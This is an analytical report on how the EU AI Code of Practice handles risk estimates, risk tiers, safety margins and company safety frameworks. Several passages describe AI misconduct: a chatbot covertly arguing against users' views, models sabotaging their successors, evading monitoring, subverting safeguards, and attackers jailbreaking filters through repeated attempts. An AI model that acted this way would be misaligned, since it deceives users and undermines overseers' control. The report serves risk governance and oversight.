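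*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, reports four experiments of that kind. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours on average. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

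The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. This last result matters because the Code's definition of harmful manipulation requires a "distortion" of beliefs or behaviour. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, much of what the experiment measured was persuasion, but the same technique would work with false claims.

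When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also point out that for mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is, and that a 14-minute conversation is hard to arrange outside a paid study.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more everyday situation. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the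 equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points. The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an open debate.

That is a fair criticism of using the larger figure alone, but the smaller figure doesn't measure the danger either. Suppose someone wants to change minds among a million people. Open conversations, at 21 points, would change 210,000 minds if everybody took part, but only 4,200 if 2% did. Covert argument, at 1 point, would change 10,000. The covert method therefore changes more minds if fewer than about one person in 21 would agree to an open conversation. But it requires control over the chatbot that people use every day. The provider and any company that builds a popular product on the model have that control, but a foreign influence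 operation usually does not.

A provider cannot estimate the probability of large-scale harm from either experiment alone. It would also need to know how likely someone is to attempt an AI persuasion campaign, how many people the campaign would reach, whether opponents would respond with AI too, and whether a shift in opinion would change a vote or a law. The participants were members of the public, so the results are weak evidence of how AI would affect the "high-stakes decision-makers" in the Code's definition. A campaign aimed at one minister could cause serious harm without measurably changing average opinion.

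Real-world evidence could fill some of these gaps. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no sign of AI persuasion working outside studies, although campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. A provider could reasonably lower its risk estimate for open campaigns on this basis, since people would tend to notice them. The lack of visible cases is weaker evidence about covert influence, which people cannot reasonably detect and which is a particular focus of the Code.

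Providers hold some of the missing information, such as how often people discuss politics with their chatbots. The Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss how to apply the Code in meetings chaired by the AI Office, took up manipulation scenarios in March 2026. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office discussed at the taskforce's 17 July meeting how information on models' real-world use and behaviour could support risk assessments and complement pre-release tests. For manipulation, this information could be more useful than another persuasion experiment, because the experiments don't measure exposure. A provider can't have such data for a model it hasn't released, but it can use data from its earlier models.

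### The estimate

Under Measure 3.4, the provider turns all this into an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. It must use state-of-the-art methods and take account of the earlier steps and of any serious incidents. The format is almost entirely up to the provider. Samwald and colleagues allow a risk score, a matrix, a probability distribution or any other adequate format, and the estimate may be in numbers, in words or in a mixture of the two. They give three examples:

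- a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a matrix of words, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high"
- a matrix of numbers, which combines a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros

The three formats differ greatly in how specific a claim the provider makes. Suppose a provider estimates a 1–5% chance of a cyberattack that causes €1–10 billion of damage. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives an expected loss of €10 million to €500 million. The AI Office could still learn something from this fifty-fold range, and later events could provide evidence against it. If another provider looked at the same evidence and wrote "moderate", the AI Office would not know whether the two providers agreed.

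Numerical estimates can be incomplete too. The example in Measure 3.4 gives no time period, and 1–5% a year is a very different risk from 1–5% over the model's lifetime. Euros are a natural unit for damage from cyberattacks, but they are less suited to measuring deaths and hardly suited to measuring the harm from an election decided by deception.

There is a decent case for letting providers estimate risk in words instead of numbers. No large-scale loss of control has ever happened, so a provider has no frequency to work from, and a figure such as 0.3% would suggest a precision that nobody has. The case is weaker for cyber offence, where a provider can use data on past attacks and insurance losses. Verbal estimates make it hard to learn from mistakes. Under the Code, a provider setting its safety margin should consider the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which is difficult to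 check if those assessments used only words such as "moderate".

Measure 3.4 does not require a provider to define terms such as "moderate" or to use the same format for all four risks. A provider could express cyber offence in euros, CBRN as a matrix of words and manipulation as a single score, which would make the risks hard to compare. The Model Report limits this freedom a little. In it, the provider must justify its estimates, describe the results of its risk modelling and explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, so the AI Office can at least ask what "moderate" means. The provider must then take this analysis into account when it applies its acceptance criteria.

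## How acceptance criteria and risk tiers work

A provider uses the acceptance criteria in its Framework to determine whether a risk estimate, such as "moderate" or a 1–5% chance of harm, allows it to release a model. Measure 4.1 covers how to write and apply these criteria, and Measure 4.2 covers what the provider must do with the result.

The criteria for the four specified risks must include risk tiers. For example, a tier for cyber risk might begin where a model solves half of a given set of hacking tasks.

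### What a tier must contain

Every tier has to describe model capabilities. A provider may add propensities, risk estimates or "other suitable metrics", but it can't use these alone. "More than a 1% chance a year of causing €1 billion of damage" is therefore not a valid tier on its own, though it might be a sensible limit. The rule is practical because a provider can test a model's capabilities before anyone outside the company uses it. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had accepted a similar argument from stakeholders that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities.

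Propensities matter most for loss of control. A tier defined only by capabilities puts an obedient model and an equally skilled deceitful one on the same level. A provider could separate them with a tier that applies when a model can do a day's engineering work unsupervised and also hides its mistakes in more than one in a thousand test runs. The Code permits a propensity criterion like the one about hiding mistakes, but does not require it.

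Tiers describe capabilities, so they are in different units from the provider's estimate of probability and severity. Measure II.4.1 of the third draft required estimates to be comparable with the acceptance criteria. For the main risks, it also required providers to try to express their estimates as "systemic risk indicators", numerical measures of progress towards a tier. The final text has no such indicators, so each provider decides in its Framework how to combine a "moderate" estimate with a test score.

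A tier must also be measurable. The glossary doesn't define the word, but a natural reading is that two competent teams testing the same model should be able to agree on whether it has reached the tier. "Raises the share of novices who complete a stand-in laboratory task from 10% to 30%" meets that standard, while "could seriously help a terrorist" is too vague. A tier doesn't have to be a number, since experts can also grade a model against a written scale. A measurable tier may still be a poor one, because a provider can measure a model's score on a multiple-choice test precisely without learning much about how far the model would help someone build a weapon.

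Finally, the tiers for each risk must always include at least one that the model has not reached. A single tier above the model's present level is enough to meet this condition. A provider with only that tier has set no safeguards for its model's current level and in effect treats everything below the tier as acceptable, which is reasonable if the tier is low but hard to defend if it is very high.

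The Code requires tiers to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify how high to set them. The word drew complaints during drafting. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* counted it 107 times in the third draft's safety section and asked who would decide what it meant. The final glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A provider therefore can't justify a high tier by its convenience, but the definition doesn't help it choose between thresholds of 40% and 60% on a set of hacking tasks.

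### Other criteria, and the duty to justify

A provider may use criteria other than tiers only if the risk is not one of the four risks the Code specifies and tiers do not suit it. For example, a provider might decide that discrimination by its model is a systemic risk. Biased hiring advice doesn't necessarily get worse as models become more capable, so tiers based on capability would be of little use. The provider could instead set a maximum difference between the model's error rates for different ethnic groups.

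The drafters added this exception in the third draft, after stakeholders objected that tiers would not suit every risk. It does not cover harmful manipulation, even though tests for manipulation are among the least developed. A provider must still write at least one tier for manipulation, even if it finds no good way to divide that risk into tiers.

The provider must also describe how it will use the criteria and justify how their use "ensures" that each identified risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. The Code does not define "overall systemic risk". If a cyber tier starts at 50% of tasks solved, a serious justification would have to explain why a model that solves 45% cannot do unacceptable damage without the tier's safeguards, and why a model that solves 55% cannot do so with them. The sentence "we consider risks below Tier 2 acceptable" does not explain why those risks are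 acceptable.

### What happens when a model reaches a tier

When a model reaches a risk tier, Measure 1.1 calls for the mitigations that the Framework ties to that tier. These include safety mitigations, which change how the model behaves or who can use it, and security mitigations, which stop people from stealing the model. If the provider has these in place and they work well enough, it can find the risk acceptable and release the model even though it has reached the tier.

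A filter on a model's answers reduces what a customer can do with the model's underlying abilities but doesn't change the abilities themselves. Measure 4.1 defines a risk tier by capabilities, while the glossary says a tier corresponds to "a certain level of systemic risk". These definitions are consistent if the tier describes the risk before safeguards and the provider's decision is about the risk that remains after them.

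Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and retraining the model to remove its refusals. Even a provider that has installed every safeguard on its list cannot honestly find the risk acceptable if testers defeat the filters within hours.

A model can also pose an unacceptable risk without reaching any tier. For example, open-ended testing might reveal a route to harm that the provider never considered when it wrote its tiers. The third draft explicitly required the provider to explain in its Framework how it would recognise an unacceptable risk independently of its tiers. The final Code omits this sentence, but the duty to take the whole analysis into account has the same effect.

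Timing is another difficulty. Measure 1.1 refers to mitigations needed "once" a model reaches a tier, but a thief can steal a model on the day its training ends, so protection against theft has to come earlier. Measure 4.2 partly covers this, because it applies both when a risk is unacceptable and when the provider can reasonably foresee that it soon will be. The third draft was more definite. At each development milestone, a provider had to check whether the model might reach a tier without adequate mitigations before the next milestone. If so, the provider had to put the mitigations in place first.

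### When a model reaches the top tier

Suppose a provider has defined two cyber risk tiers and its new model reaches the higher one. The provider must have in place the safeguards it attached to that tier. It also no longer satisfies Measure 4.1, which requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. It therefore has to add a third tier, describe the safeguards that would go with it, and update its Framework, including a changelog that explains what changed and why.

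When a model reaches the top tier, the provider therefore adds a higher one rather than having to stop, and could repeat this indefinitely. Critics may find that alarming, but fixed tiers would have problems too. Nobody could have defined sensible tiers in 2025 for every later model, and a provider can hardly make a tier measurable if no existing test is difficult enough to detect it. Even the next tier may require new tests if the current model already solves nearly every task in the old ones.

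If the provider sets the new tier just above its present model, the next model will probably trigger new safeguards, whereas if the tier is far above, several generations of models may pass before the Framework requires anything more. The Code addresses this directly only by requiring providers to justify their tiers.

### The safety margin

Under Measure 4.1, the safety margin must be appropriate for the risk and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas.

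- **The sources of the risk.** A model's capabilities can improve after the assessment, for instance because the provider trains it further or customers connect it to new tools.
- **The assessment.** Testers may not have brought out everything the model can do, and similar assessments may have been wrong in the past.
- **The mitigations.** People may get around the safeguards or switch them off. The Code also mentions mitigations being "subverted", and Measure 5.1 makes clear elsewhere that a model might do this itself.

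The margin can be numerical or qualitative. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for the March 2025 draft of the Code, uses both. Where a test is precise enough, the provider sets a numerical margin based on the accuracy of past evaluations and makes it larger for more severe risks. Elsewhere, the provider relies on expert judgement, cautious milestones and extra effort to bring out the model's abilities. Qualitative margins are harder to check, but a made-up number would be no better. In either case, the Model Report must give details of the margins.

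### A worked example

A provider might set its cyber risk tier to begin when a model solves 50% of the tasks in a test suite. If its new model solves 38%, the provider might add 10 percentage points to allow for incomplete testing and 5 for improvements after release. The total is 53%, so the provider treats the model as having reached the tier.

The provider should base the 10-point allowance on evidence. Suppose that, after the provider released its last three models, outside testers got scores from them that were 6, 9 and 12 points higher than its own. The average gap is 9 points, but an allowance of 10 would have been too small for one of the three models, so a cautious provider might choose 12 or more. The Code's phrase about the historical accuracy of assessments suggests this sort of evidence.

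The Code doesn't lay down how to combine the allowances either, and in this example the method decides the outcome.

| What the provider does | Calculation | Result | Tier reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves no margin | 38 | 38% | No |
| Adds the two allowances | 38 + 10 + 5 | 53% | Yes |
| Combines them as independent random errors | 38 + √(10² + 5²) | 49.2% | No |
| Tests more thoroughly, finds a score of 40% and cuts the testing allowance to 3 | 40 + 3 + 5 | 48% | No |

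Adding the allowances is easier to defend here than combining them as random errors, although the latter is standard practice in much of science. Random errors can cancel out, since one may be too high while the other is too low. These allowances cover effects that both push the true figure up, because incomplete testing makes a model look weaker than it is and later improvements make it stronger. The last row is legitimate, and it gives the provider a good incentive, because better testing allows a narrower margin. The extra testing could also have worked against the provider. If it had produced a score of 43%, the total would have been 51%.

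Suppose the provider adds the allowances to the model's score of 38% and gets 53%. Its Framework requires four safeguards at this tier: identity checks for customers who want advanced hacking help, monitoring of how people use the model, filters on its answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model. If all four are in place and have withstood testing, the provider may be able to find the risk acceptable immediately. It then explains in the Model Report why it treated the score as 53% and why the safeguards are enough.

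If the filters are not ready, Measure 4.2 bars the provider from going ahead. The provider might restrict the release to vetted security companies, if that reduces the risk enough, or keep the model off the market until the filters are ready and then reassess it. The model will still count as having reached the tier then, because filters don't change its score on the test suite, though removing hacking material from its training data might. The provider hopes the second assessment will show a smaller remaining risk.

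At this point, the provider accounts for uncertainty about its mitigations. Suppose the Framework requires filters that stop 95% of attempts to get forbidden help, and the new filters stop 96%. The provider subtracts 3 percentage points for tricks that attackers will discover later, leaving 93%, so the filters fail and the provider has to improve them.

If a safeguard blocks 96% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has about an 87% chance of getting through at least once. If it blocks 99%, the chance is still about 39%. A sensible provider would therefore also look at how quickly it detects and bans people who keep trying.

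Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as release, and the glossary's definition of use includes the provider's own. A company therefore can't simply keep a model with unacceptable risks in-house and use it there. However, the actions the measure names mostly concern the market, such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, and they don't include pausing training.

Some providers let anyone download a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. A provider can stop offering such a model, but it can't retrieve the copies, and people can retrain their copies to stop refusing harmful requests. A provider that plans an open release needs a wider safety margin than one that keeps the model on its own servers, because it will have few ways to correct a mistake.

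### The "unacceptable" tiers of March 2025

The third draft referred more bluntly to "unacceptable systemic risk tiers". A LexisNexis summary described providers as separating risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers. The drafters illustrated the idea with two partial examples, but said they did not endorse the substance of either.

The drafters' cyber example was a tier that a model should not reach without mitigations. A model in this tier can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost. Before a model reached the tier, its provider would need security meant to stop sophisticated state attackers, which is level SL4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. The drafters added that such security did not yet exist.

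The loss of control example was a tier that a model should never reach, in which it sabotages its successors by poisoning their training data and planting hidden weaknesses in the code that runs them. Here, mitigations such as monitoring and fine-tuning were meant to keep the model below the tier.

For cyber offence, "unacceptable" thus meant unacceptable unless the provider had taken precautions, while for sabotage it meant unacceptable in any case. METR's template for this draft mixes up the two meanings. It defines an unacceptable tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable "without adequate safety and security measures", and it lists the safeguards a provider needs before releasing a model that reaches the cyber tier. But under its general rule, a risk is acceptable only if the measured level stays sufficiently below the unacceptable tier and the mitigations also work. A provider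 that followed this rule literally could never release a model that had reached the tier, so the list of safeguards would have no use.

The final wording removes this confusion. A tier is a level of capability, and the provider judges acceptability later, after considering the safeguards. The change also makes it easier for a company to admit that its model has reached a tier, since it no longer has to call the tier unacceptable at the same time.

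The final text also made the commitment about whether to proceed firmer. In the third draft, signatories promised to use the comparison with their criteria "to inform the decision" about proceeding. Under Measure 4.2, they may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. This leaves less room to weigh an unacceptable risk against commercial reasons for a release, though the practical difference may be modest because METR's template for the draft already included a commitment not to proceed unless the risks were acceptable.

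The drafters also gave several things up. The third draft required a Framework to:

- justify each tier by connecting it to a harmful outcome, for instance through a scenario
- describe the mitigations for each tier in as much detail as the science allowed, together with their foreseeable limitations
- admit, where appropriate, that no mitigations yet existed for a tier
- set out the conditions under which the provider would not go ahead because its mitigations were insufficient, and the steps for stopping and falling back on another model

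The final version asks for a "high-level description" of the mitigations and a general justification of the criteria. Some of the draft's other requirements survive in the Model Report, which must describe the limitations of the safety mitigations. But a provider writes that report for a particular model, when it already has a strong interest in releasing it. The draft would have required such admissions in the provider's standing policy, possibly long before any model was ready. The most serious loss is the duty to describe the conditions for stopping. Readers of a Framework could have held the provider to that description later, whereas a list of safeguards for a tier shows only what the provider plans to do if all goes well.

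The final wording also makes it harder to define a tier that no model should ever reach. The draft's sabotage example describes a model's behaviour, but Measure 4.1 requires tiers to be defined by capabilities. Many useful models may have the programming skill to plant a weakness in code, so a tier based on that skill alone might include them. A provider could still combine the skill with a propensity in its definition, or voluntarily promise never to release a model above a certain level, but the Code no longer prompts it to set such a limit.

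AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the risk tiers as a form of pre-commitment, in which companies decide in advance which levels of capability would be unacceptable. That description is closer to the March draft than to the final text, which requires signatories to decide in advance where the levels lie and roughly which safeguards go with each.

A provider must finalise its Framework before release, but nothing in Measures 4.1 and 4.2 requires it to fix its tiers before it sees the test results. The third draft described acceptance criteria as "pre-defined", a word these measures do not use. The company in the example could respond to its 53% by moving the start of the tier to 60%. The Code discourages this but does not forbid it. The company would have to record the change in the changelog and justify the new figure, and an honest explanation would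 look bad.

Until the third draft, providers had to define risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The drafters dropped this requirement because it contradicted the freedom they gave each provider to define its own tiers.

### How METR's templates write a tier

METR rewrote its template for the final Code in August 2025 and again in November. Comparing the versions shows what changes when a provider has to make a risk tier measurable.

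| Template | Where the cyber tier begins | Protection against theft | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the March 2025 draft | Autonomous attacks of nation-state sophistication and scale, at or below the cost of human experts | RAND SL3 | Identity checks, monitoring, best-effort refusals and filters |
| August 2025 | 50% success on hacking challenges that take a median expert 8 hours | RAND SL3 | The same |
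| November 2025, tier 1 | The same as in August | RAND SL3 | The same |
| November 2025, tier 2 | 50% success on challenges that take a median expert 40 hours | RAND SL4 | Only highly vetted users, real-time monitoring, limits on use, and a presumption against open release |

The March draft's wording is hard to test, because nobody can have a model attack a foreign power grid to see whether it matches a state's hackers. In August, METR instead referred to "damaging" attacks and tied the tier to a success rate. A provider can now collect challenges, time human experts on them, and check whether the model solves half of those that take the experts about eight hours.

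The new tier is clearer and probably much lower, because a task that takes one expert a working day requires far less work than a state operation, which may occupy a team for months. The safeguards stayed the same, so a provider using the August template would need them earlier. The August text still refers in passing to "this unacceptable systemic risk tier", a phrase left over from the old approach.

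The drawback of this precision is that the provider now measures a proxy for the danger, and METR itself warns that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto the capacity for real-world harm. A model might solve day-long puzzles and still fail against a company that is monitoring for attacks. It might also help a skilled criminal a great deal while failing most of the challenges on its own. METR suggests that a provider may need several tiers to cover such scenarios, for example one for help to novices and another for help to experts.

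Measure 4.1 requires a further tier once a model has reached the first, and the second tier in the November version is an example. Its safeguards are much stricter than those of the first. Before development begins, the provider must have SL4 security and tell government cybersecurity agencies what it expects the model to be able to do. The provider then tests the model in isolated environments and limits access to its full hacking abilities to a small group of vetted people.

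METR's CBRN tier begins when a model significantly raises the chances that non-experts succeed with a chemical or biological weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. To make this measurable, METR uses as reference points three models whose developers had applied extra safeguards as a precaution: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it does about as well as these on biological benchmarks, unless better evidence shows otherwise. This is convenient, but it relies on the three developers' judgment, so if they were too cautious or too relaxed, everyone who uses the method will repeat their error.

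The tier also leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, on the grounds that radiological weapons would kill relatively few people and nuclear materials are very hard to get. Both belong to the Code's CBRN category, so a provider that copied the tier would still have to assess them and explain why it doesn't need a tier for them.

For loss of control, METR has two tiers. The AI research tier begins when a model completes, with 50% reliability, realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or when it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. The sabotage tier begins when a model could, for example, undermine safety research or escape monitoring inside the company. METR suggests this probably takes high reliability on long projects but gives no score, so a provider would have to supply the measurement itself.

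METR's template does not define a risk tier for harmful manipulation. The version for the March draft included a tier about manipulating people at scale into harmful actions, with a note that the definition needed to be more specific. In August, METR replaced that tier with a placeholder, "a measurable risk tier should be defined". The August version lists safeguards for the undefined tier, including usage policies, filters and cooperation with social media platforms.

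METR does not present these tiers and mitigations as a standard to aim for. In August it warned that the listed mitigations might be insufficient for their tiers, and in November it wrote that it did not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. A provider could copy the form of these tiers exactly and still lack the justification that Measure 4.1 requires.

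## The tiers providers have written for each category

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published the levels at which they think a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI calls these levels risk tiers, as the Code does, while Google calls them capability levels and Anthropic calls them thresholds. Most of the levels describe what a model could help someone do, and very few include a number.

### Compliance documents and general policies

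OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It is both the public summary of OpenAI's Framework under the Code and the safety framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). OpenAI published it on 28 May 2026, almost ten months after the EU duties began to apply and about two months before the Commission could enforce them. According to OpenAI (2026), an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, remains the foundation of how the company manages its most serious risks.

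Anthropic also has two documents. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the better known of the two, is voluntary and dates back to 2023. In December 2025 the company added a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it described as serving SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The framework is the document that matters for the Code. According to Anthropic, it has its own tiered system covering all four specified risks, and those tiers need not match the thresholds in the voluntary policy. The thresholds discussed below come from the voluntary policy, so a gap in them doesn't show that Anthropic has failed to follow the Code.

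Google uses one document for everything, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. It is a general safety policy, and Google DeepMind dates its first version to May 2024, more than a year before the Code. Google has since adapted it, and version 3.1, from April 2026, has an explicit step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable and uses some of the Code's vocabulary, such as safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

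In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI tentatively welcomed Google's decision not to write a separate compliance document. A single policy makes it easier to see whether a company makes the same promises to the regulator as to everyone else.

Other signatories have policies too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including those of Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and xAI, but none from Mistral. The Future of Life Institute (2025) dates xAI's Risk Management Framework to 20 August 2025, six weeks after the Code came out.

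The table shows the levels in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, Google's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. "SL" refers to RAND's security scale.

| Risk | Company | Levels and the conditions that define them | What reaching a level triggers | Reached by current models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | OpenAI | Tier 1: minimal advantage over public information, or minor help to experts. Tier 2: meaningful help that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Tier 3: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention | No safeguards specified by tier | Not stated |
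| CBRN | Google | Tracked level: help to actors with low to medium resources that could lead to "significant but not severe" harm. Critical level: help to the same actors that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Tracked: safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk. Critical: also a safety case and SL2+ | Not stated |
| CBRN | Anthropic | First threshold: significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapons. Second: replaces the rare experts needed for novel weapons | First: the company's "ASL-3" protections. Second: the same or stronger, for more kinds of use | Protections for the first are in place |
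| Cyber offence | OpenAI | Tier 1: help equal to public resources, or material help with known methods. Tier 2: removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Tier 3: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | No safeguards specified by tier | Not stated |
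| Cyber offence | Google | Critical level: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Safeguards, a safety case and SL2+ | Not stated |
| Cyber offence | Anthropic | No threshold in the voluntary policy | | |
| Loss of control | OpenAI | Tier 1: complex tasks below expert level, with deception only when heavily prompted. Tier 2: broadly expert level, and can reliably evade many kinds of detection. Tier 3: better than the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out evasion | No safeguards specified by tier | Not stated |
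| Loss of control | Google | Tracked level: Google can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. Critical levels: AI progress has accelerated substantially; the model can fully automate any Google team that improves AI capabilities | Tracked: periodic risk assessments. Critical: safeguards, a safety case, and SL3 or SL4 | Not stated |
| Loss of control | Anthropic | First threshold: widely trusted systems that could plausibly carry out irreversible sabotage. Second: the model can replace all the company's researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed | First: public reports on capabilities, behaviour and monitoring. Second: security research, close logging of AI development and outside review | Second: yes, on expectation (November 2026) |
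| Harmful manipulation | OpenAI | No tier in the public summary | Monitoring after release | |
| Harmful manipulation | Google | Critical level, "exploratory": can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm "at severe scale" | Safeguards, a safety case and SL2+ | Not stated |
| Harmful manipulation | Anthropic | No threshold in the voluntary policy | | |

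A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google added SL2+ to the scale, which is SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response.

OpenAI describes its safeguards in general terms and promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but it doesn't tie specific safeguards to tiers. Its older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, rules out deploying a model that reaches a "High" threshold until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and requires safeguards during development as well for a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold. Tiers 2 and 3 look like counterparts of High and Critical, though the newer document doesn't connect them. The full Framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office should describe the safeguards for each tier.

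### CBRN

OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish between helping people with little training make a known weapon and helping skilled people make a new one. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic describes the less skilled group similarly, giving an undergraduate science degree as an example. Google refers to people's resources instead of their training, so its critical level could include a well-trained biologist with little money.

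A tier about help also needs a point of comparison. OpenAI's Tier 2 measures a model's help against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google compares it with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's second threshold uses a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline is a sensible choice. If each new model only had to be compared with last year's, every one of them might add just a little, and no model would ever reach the tier, even after the total help had become very large. (Google considers what rival models already offer at a later stage, when it judges the remaining risk.)

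The three companies differ most on how much harm has to be possible. Suppose a model reliably helps chemistry graduates make a known chemical weapon that could kill about 60 people:

- Under OpenAI's wording the model reaches Tier 2, which requires only that a novice can create a known threat. The case also passes the figure of 50 deaths in a single incident that OpenAI gives, alongside $1 billion in damage, in its general definition of systemic risk.
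- It probably doesn't reach Anthropic's first threshold. That threshold requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and the policy uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.
- In Google's case, it depends on whether 60 deaths would be "significant" or "severe". The GovAI commentary points out that Google doesn't explain the difference, although it is the only thing that separates the two CBRN levels.

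Anthropic's second threshold is the most precisely described of the three companies' CBRN levels. Anthropic revised it in May 2026 to more closely match the danger it was worried about. The threshold now covers a model that could help a well-funded team do everything from designing a novel weapon to using it. The weapon could cause an event as bad as COVID-19 or worse. Such a team might have millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from top universities, but without the model it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A provider can test parts of this, for instance by comparing the model's work with a specialist's, but it can't test the whole path from design to use.

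None of these documents has a proper tier for nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic's voluntary thresholds leave them out, and Google's levels include them only by name. OpenAI explains that the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. These are good reasons for treating nuclear weapons differently, but they apply much less well to radiological weapons, because a device that spreads radioactive material needs neither fissile material nor a nuclear weapon design. OpenAI says it will keep working on both risks.

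The evidence about which CBRN levels current models have reached is only indirect. For its first threshold, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve" its existing protections, which include AI filters on dangerous requests and answers, and vetting for users who need an exemption. Anthropic also released one of its 2026 models in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

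OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. The extra safeguards on METR's CBRN reference models suggest that OpenAI and Google were already close to their middle or critical levels in 2025.

### Cyber offence

OpenAI has the most detailed set of cyber tiers. Its Tier 1 is broad, with examples ranging from generic questions about attack methods to helping with coordinated campaigns against several organisations, so even a model in the lowest tier may contribute to a serious attack. In Tier 2, the model removes whatever was limiting a small group of attackers, for example by running an entire attack itself. Tier 3 requires the model either to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

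OpenAI describes these tiers as "measurable thresholds", but the published descriptions contain no success rate, test score or sum of money. Two testers could see the same model break into the same network and still disagree about whether the network was "reasonably hardened". METR's template avoids this problem by tying its tier to a success rate. OpenAI does set performance levels in advance on its own tests, but the public doesn't know the figures, though the AI Office may. A model that reaches one of these levels may have crossed a threshold. The company then makes a "holistic judgment" that also considers expert testing and the quality of the evidence.

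In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) made much the same complaint about OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. It found the indicators mostly qualitative and saw no clear link between them and specific tests. OpenAI's new compliance document therefore didn't fix a weakness that others had already pointed out in public.

Google's single cyber level has a different problem, which is that Google can't tell whether a model has reached it without first estimating harm. A model reaches the level when it provides enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Capability-based tiers were partly meant to avoid this kind of prediction. Google does test models against specific attack scenarios, which must involve some more concrete idea of what counts as enough help. It also uses "alert thresholds" to flag that a model might reach a critical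 level before the next full assessment. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold.

The company recommends only SL2+ for models that reach its cyber level, although it acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal them. It argues that, given automated defences and society's ability to adapt, the benefits of stronger security would not justify the harm to innovation. METR's template requires SL3 for its first cyber tier, so the company and METR disagree about how well defenders would cope if the model were stolen.

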